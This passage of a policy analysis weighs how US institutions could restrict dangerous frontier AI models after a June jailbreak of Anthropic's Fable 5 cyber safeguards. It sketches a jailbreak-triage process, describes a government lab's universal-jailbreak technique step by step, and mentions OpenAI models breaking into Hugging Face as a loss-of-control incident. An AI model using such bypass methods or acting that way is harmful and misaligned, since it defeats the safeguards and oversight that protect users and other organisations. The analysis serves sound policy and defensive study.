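| Grounding a type of aircraft | An unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in others of the same design | The FAA | A federal appeals court | Each aircraft returns after the inspection or repair that the FAA specifies |
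| Stopping a medical device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A hearing within 10 days | The FDA cancels the order if the grounds were inadequate, or ends it once the maker has dealt with the danger |
| Suspending a drug's approval | An imminent hazard to public health | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who cannot delegate the decision | An expedited hearing | The government restores or withdraws the approval |
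| The June order | An "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce | Mainly appeals within Commerce | "Until further notice" |

These regulators can all act before they have proof. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, when satellite data and wreckage suggested a link with the first. Most other major aviation authorities had already done so. Commerce was therefore not unusual in restricting a product within days on incomplete evidence.

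Unlike Commerce, the FAA set a condition for ending its order. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and 18 days later it approved an inspection procedure. Airlines could then return each plane to service as soon as it passed. In June, officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, whereas the FAA did not require Boeing to prove that no 737-9 would ever have another accident.

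The device law's deadline would also have helped. A hearing within ten days of Lutnick's letter would have taken place by June 22, four days before Commerce first eased the order. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with weaker models, and Commerce would have had to explain what was wrong with it.

The comparison with aircraft repairs has limits because attackers look for ways around a fix to an AI model, so a retest has to include people trying to defeat it. Aviation also shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and its own staff did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI regulator that depended on developers to test their own models could make the same mistake.

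### The June case under a better procedure

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each attack, try variations, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide what to disclose. Suppose a regulator had such a process in June, with the power to impose temporary restrictions, and its testers had been given Fable 5 and its safeguards before the release.

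Under such a procedure, Amazon would have sent the regulator and Anthropic the exact prompts and the model's answers on Thursday, June 11. The regulator would have given Anthropic a contact and a deadline for its first response, so nobody would have had to rely on a phone call between a chief executive and a Cabinet secretary.

On Friday morning, testers reproduce the bypass using an ordinary account. They then give the same tasks to Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which find the same vulnerabilities and can also reproduce the exploit demonstration. By the afternoon, the testers know that Amazon's results show little or no capability gain, but not yet whether the technique would work on harder tasks.

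The regulator has to decide over the weekend what to do. It issues a written order, valid for 72 hours, requiring Anthropic to send all requests to find or exploit vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8. The filter must be broad enough to catch requests that look like ordinary code review, because the bypass used such requests. Programmers lose some of Fable 5's help with debugging, but people using it for other work, such as writing a cover letter, notice no change. If a quick test shows that the broader filter misses the technique, the order extends to all programming requests.

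Mythos 5 stays online because it never depended on the filters in question. If officials distrust one of its partners, they open a separate case with evidence about that partner, and the regulator can suspend only that partner's access.

On Saturday and Sunday, testers use the bypass on several "high-uplift" tasks, which Anthropic already separates from routine bug-finding. These include finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. The testers also ask the model to develop working exploits. People who did not design the original safeguards write variations on Amazon's prompts.

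On Monday, June 15, the regulator scores the jailbreak. If the jailbreak failed on the harder tasks, the score is CJS-0, the restriction ends that evening, and Anthropic can improve its filters at its own pace. If it worked on a few of those tasks, the regulator extends the restriction for up to two weeks and sends Anthropic the evidence and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic has 48 hours to respond and can ask a judge for a ruling that week. If the jailbreak gave testers most of Mythos 5's abilities, the regulator suspends all public access to Fable 5.

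Anthropic then trains a new classifier. In reality, this took less than 18 days. Testers try the old prompts and new variations, and check how many harmless requests the classifier blocks by mistake. Once the conditions are met, Fable 5 returns to full service and the regulator publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. If the regulator takes no further action by June 29, the restriction expires.

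In the mildest outcome, Fable 5's users would have had weaker help with security work for three days. In the worst, the public would still have lost access to the model, but everyone would have had better evidence that this was necessary.

### What testers would still dispute

The testers would have to choose the harder tasks, and their choice could decide the result. According to Anthropic, Amazon had found only already known vulnerabilities. A model may have read about such flaws during training, so finding them shows little about its ability to discover new ones. If the testers chose very obscure flaws, Fable 5 might fail for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. Testing Mythos 5 on the same tasks would help. If Mythos 5 also failed a task, that task would show nothing about the bypass.

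A failed attack is also weak evidence that no attack can succeed. CNAS describes how quickly the balance between attack and defence can change. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of its defences. The next month, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method. It first adds random distortions to forbidden requests until some get through, and uses the share that get through as a score. The attacker then improves the attack text to keep the score high while gradually removing the distortions, until the undistorted requests work too. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours.

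People could also disagree about what a classifier's success rate means. Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts may not be independent, and a hundred suspicious requests might get the account closed. The regulator would have to test repeated attempts with account monitoring switched on before deciding whether 99% is enough.

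Some evidence would come from intelligence agencies, such as a report that a foreign service was already using the bypass, and officials could not share all of it with Anthropic. A judge could read it in private, as judges do in other national security cases, but Anthropic would find it hard to answer evidence it had not seen.

### Do published thresholds age quickly or help attackers?

Any fixed threshold for AI is likely to become outdated. The state laws' computing threshold may already miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Thresholds based on danger are harder to set because developers have to choose a baseline to compare a model with. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described that choice as an open question.

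Congress could let an agency set the thresholds. Anthropic suggests that the agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and that a threshold based on abilities may eventually have to replace one based on computing power. A yearly review seems slow when a model can go from launch to worldwide shutdown in three days, so the agency could also review its thresholds whenever a new model did much better than earlier ones on the agency's tests.

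A standard based on comparison with widely available tools, like the severity scale, stays current without being rewritten. But as open-weight models improve, more dangerous abilities would count as already available, until hardly any jailbreak scored above zero. A law would therefore also need some fixed limits. For example, officials should be able to act if a model can help an amateur shut down a power grid, even if other models can do the same.

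The worry about helping attackers applies more to the tests than to the thresholds. A published rule might tell a criminal only what he could have guessed, such as that officials are concerned about ransomware. Anthropic already publishes a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and anyone with an account can learn much of it by trial and error. The test questions and the details of an unfixed jailbreak would be far more useful to an attacker, and a regulator can keep those secret.

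Security researchers already handle software flaws in much the same way: they tell the company first and publish later. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 lets researchers report a jailbreak to other affected developers, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme covers only cybersecurity, and most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Someone who found a way to get biological weapons advice from another developer's model might have no agreed procedure for reporting it.

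## Which institution should hold those powers?

Members of Congress have proposed giving these powers to various institutions, from existing departments to a new cabinet agency, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Whichever institution gets the powers will need enough technical staff to evaluate models itself. It will also have to resist pressure from developers, who may persuade it to regulate them leniently, which is known as capture, and from a president, who may use it to punish companies he dislikes or protect those he favours.

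### Keep the existing powers and amend them

The existing powers let officials act quickly. Lutnick's letter took two models offline in under five hours, without a new agency or budget. Officials could also act on Amazon's report without revealing to attackers how the bypass worked. BIS has staff who license sensitive technology, the NSA has cyberattack experts, and CAISI has staff who test models. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling suggests that judges will defer to officials who act on incomplete evidence about national security.

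The administration favours this approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Export controls remain available if a company doesn't cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one.

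Congress could fix many of the defects in these powers. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of a model, and Congress could add a published standard, an expiry date for each letter and a prompt hearing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would also give an existing department, Homeland Security, the power to order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

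The main objection to relying on export law is that it restricts only foreigners' access. A criminal in Ohio who gets around Fable 5's filters is as dangerous as one in Romania, but giving him access is not an export. In June, Americans lost the model only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. Otherwise, the criminal in Ohio would have kept his account. Congress cannot solve this problem by amending the export rules unless it extends them to domestic access, and they would then no longer be export rules. The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem because a shutdown applies to all users.

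### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, shows how much a general regulator can do without new legislation. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation it began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

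The FTC can therefore compel companies to hand over the kind of evidence that the voluntary federal review only requests. Its authority does not depend on whether a model's weights crossed a border or whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. An investigation can also affect a company before any ruling. Anthropic said this investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

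But consumer protection law mostly applies after a product is on sale. The FTC does not approve models before release, and it can most easily bring a case when a company has said something false about safety. A case over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would be harder, because the victim was another company and OpenAI had not sold it the models that attacked it.

The FTC's independence is also in doubt. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the FTC's chairman and Clayton would lead the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The chairman therefore helps ask companies for voluntary commitments while his agency is investigating at least two of those companies. No public evidence shows that he has used the subpoenas to win concessions, but a company deciding whether to refuse a White House request could hardly ignore them.

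### Give CAISI a statutory mandate

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI by statute and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge large developers and the auditors it licenses fees up to the cost of its work. It could hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary.

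The best argument for giving CAISI these powers is that it already tests frontier models, and a new agency would need years to gain the same experience. However, the proposed budget is less than a tenth of what a single large training run may cost by 2027, according to the estimates Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The draft would have given CAISI very little power over a dangerous model. It could license auditors, receive incident reports and refer violations to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the law's publication and audit duties. Neither CAISI nor the Attorney General could block a release just because a model was dangerous. If a company shared information with CAISI under its general duties, the draft also barred governments from using that information to regulate the activity in question. OpenAI's blueprint, published the same week, had the same gap, according to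 the Institute for Security and Technology.

One reason to keep testing and enforcement apart is that developers may be less open with CAISI if it can also shut down their models. CAISI depends on them to provide early versions of those models and explain how the safeguards work. Aviation handles a similar problem by dividing the work between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and the FAA, which makes the rules and grounds planes. AI oversight could do the same, with CAISI reporting its findings to another official who decides what to do about them. A ban on any use of the findings goes much too far.

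The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), writing that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Groups representing industry, civil society and labour also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One concern was that the draft would have, for three years, overridden state laws on the development of AI models. Most of its frontier provisions would also have expired after three years. Audits would have started a year after enactment and continued every six months, allowing about four rounds before the law lapsed.

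Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to make rules and license auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer was using only internally. It also criticizes the bill for containing very little about the office that would carry it out.

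The July bill also changed what developers would have to report. Under the June draft, a critical safety incident included any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which would probably have covered Amazon's bypass of Fable 5. *The FRONTIER Act* replaced this with harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception, so the bypass would probably not count. OpenAI's break-in would count under both versions, because both include loss of control without requiring anyone to be hurt. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would give developers 72 hours to report it, instead of the draft's 15 days.

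The strongest proposal for CAISI came in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to the public. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block unacceptably dangerous ones. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities, and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

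Evaluators inside a company would learn about problems sooner than a reviewer who sees a model for 30 days, though they might also come to share the company's views. A bigger problem is that most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long wait when models' hacking abilities are growing so quickly. The Secretary's emergency powers, by contrast, would begin almost immediately.

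### Create a licensing agency or department

Under a licensing law, developers need approval before releasing a model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would approve advanced models and rely on independent organizations to test them, as Hashim and colleagues explain. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress should not repeat its mistake with social media of letting technology companies regulate themselves.

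Two other senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have proposed the Energy Department instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require testing by the department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for a company that deploys an advanced system without complying. The Energy Department would be a reasonable choice technically, since its national laboratories have supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. The idea of federal testing predates the Anthropic disputes. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarizes a failed bill for an AI Safety Review Office that would have evaluated models for national security risks.

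Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency was running and had clear rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Independent experts would advise the agency, but cabinet secretaries answer to the president. The agency would therefore have more standing than CAISI, but would not necessarily be more independent of the White House.

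The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That wording, read literally, might cover models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

The best argument for licensing is that it requires a company to show that its model is safe before releasing it. In June, officials had to find a problem, understand it and choose a response while hundreds of millions of people were using the model. A licensing agency could have examined the model before anyone depended on it. This matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release.

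### The case against any licensing power

Licensing tends to favour large companies. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, that would be 4% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the standards and hire former regulators. Exempting smaller developers reduces this problem. Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act's different requirements for different sizes of developer on similar grounds (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper.

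Licensing can also slow defenders. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, as GLM-5.2 was, a two-month licensing review would use up about 30% to 50% of the time defenders have with a new model before attackers can download a similar one. The regulator could avoid most of this loss by letting vetted security teams use the model during the review.

The third problem is harder to fix. An American licensing agency could not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights in China. It could perhaps forbid American cloud companies to host the model, but it could not stop people from downloading copies. Strict rules for American open-weight developers might therefore push their users towards Chinese models without making attackers weaker. This is a good reason to keep licensing narrow, but not to abandon it. In July, the leading American models were still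 much better at hacking than Kimi K3, so controlling how companies release them could prevent some of the worst attacks for a while.

Rozenshtein argued soon after the June order that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Critics of licensing should find this fairly persuasive, because the administration already restricts releases without such standards or process, and a narrow licensing law could leave developers freer than they are now.

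### License private auditors

The June draft also contains the most detailed plan for private auditing. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations", and each large developer would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether that framework was good enough.

Each applicant for an auditor's licence would have to explain how it would test models, keep its methods current and verify that developers fixed problems. Developers would have to give auditors timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If new information undermined an earlier audit, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

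Under these rules, an auditor investigating OpenAI's break-in could have gone beyond the limits that METR and Redwood Research accepted, and would have had to disclose any important limit on its access.

Private auditors can pay more than the government and hire more quickly, which is the main reason to use them. But the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that fails too many models may lose customers to one that fails fewer. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A simpler remedy would be for the regulator to assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

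The draft weakens another incentive for auditors to be careful. If a model caused a catastrophe after an auditor had examined it, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the auditor at all. Few firms would take the job without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but Congress could cap an auditor's liability instead of removing nearly all of it.

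Auditors would also have to make a judgement that is partly political. Under the draft, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. An auditor might therefore have to decide how much risk of a deadly cyberattack is worth accepting for faster medical research. A technical firm can help estimate the risk and the benefits, but someone the public can hold responsible should decide how to weigh them.

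The administration is trying a voluntary version. On December 3, the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their nonbinding accord, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Under the task force's plan, Clayton may also let industry leaders form their own organization to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organization would be quick and well informed, but the companies would be writing the standards for their own audits.

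### Coordinate internationally

No American regulator can do much about a model that a foreign developer trains and publishes abroad, but an international agreement could. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield that includes an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

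These proposals focus on computing power because it is easier to see and count than ideas or data. Training a large model takes specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari assessed 20 ways of using hardware to monitor or restrict AI development, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| What inspectors would want to know | What is possible now | What is missing |
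|---|---|---|
| Who is using large numbers of chips? | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Records from privately owned data centres, and a combined view across providers |
| Is a data centre training AI? | Software that identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings | Tests against operators who try to disguise the work |
| Is there an undeclared data centre? | Power readings and infrared images | A reliable way to tell AI from other heavy computing |
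| How much computing did a training run use? | The developer's own report | Tamper-resistant meters on the chips |

Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that could record some of this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an operator might be able to alter the results. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Such a system is practical because few companies make advanced chips, and that may change.

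Even perfect meters would measure only how much computing a developer used, not what the model could do or how well its safeguards worked. A treaty based on operation counts could also miss powerful models trained with less computing, as the American state laws may already do.

Governments can already cooperate on testing without a treaty, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. The June draft would have CAISI build testing facilities and share methods with allies. Testing cannot stop a dangerous release, but it can let governments warn hospitals and banks about what attackers will soon be able to download.

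### How the options compare

| | Technical staff | Independence | Speed | Funding | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | Strong, but spread across agencies | Weak protection from the White House | Hours | Existing budgets | Can restrict chips and trade, but cannot recall weights |
| CAISI with a mandate | Experienced, but needs to grow | Relies on developers' cooperation and sits within Commerce | Days, if it has emergency support | $100 million a year plus fees in the June draft | Can test them, but cannot stop foreign releases |
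| Licensing agency | Congress would have to build most of it | Depends on how the president can appoint and remove its head | Slow to approve, but acts before release | Appropriations or licence fees | Can delay American open weights; little hold over foreign ones |
| Licensed auditors | Can pay the most | Further from the White House, but developers pay | Good for regular checks, poor in an emergency | Developers | Mostly limited to developers that American law can reach |
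| International body | Only a few countries have it | Hard for one government to control | Years | Member countries | Could reach foreign developers if their governments agree |

### Capture and political misuse together

June showed that a government can be too accommodating and then too harsh within two weeks. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), President Trump's order on the voluntary review was reportedly edited to meet industry's concerns. Ten days later, Commerce restricted one company's best models without publishing a standard.

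Protecting a regulator from political misuse can expose it to industry influence, and vice versa. Suppose Congress allows an agency to act only after an outside auditor finds a serious risk. Officials then have a harder time punishing a company out of spite, but an auditor that depends on developers for work can block the agency by reporting no serious risk. If Congress instead lets the Commerce Secretary act on his own judgement, the auditor loses that influence, but the Secretary regains much of the power Lutnick used in June.

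Staffing and funding raise the same difficulty. A ban on hiring from AI companies would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also leave the agency with fewer people who understand frontier models. Fees from developers would protect its budget from an angry president, but they would make it depend on the companies it supervises. The June draft's limit on fees would slightly reduce that dependence, because CAISI could not raise more money by being friendlier to developers.

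Letting several institutions enforce the law is better protection, since a company or a president would have to influence all of them. The June draft would let state attorneys general receive incident and audit reports and sue developers for penalties. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it for a small penalty. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case continue, or by requiring a judge to approve the settlement.

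The same reasoning supports dividing the work among institutions. CAISI could test models and publish its conclusions, while a separate official, confirmed by the Senate, could decide whether to restrict a model. The official's orders would expire unless a court extended them. Auditors assigned by the regulator could carry out regular inspections inside companies, and licences could be compulsory only for the most dangerous models. This arrangement would be slower and more expensive than a letter from the Commerce Secretary. It would also need emergency powers, so that a dangerous model did not stay online while the institutions disagreed.

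The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE draft had support from both parties, since Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. The July version was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.
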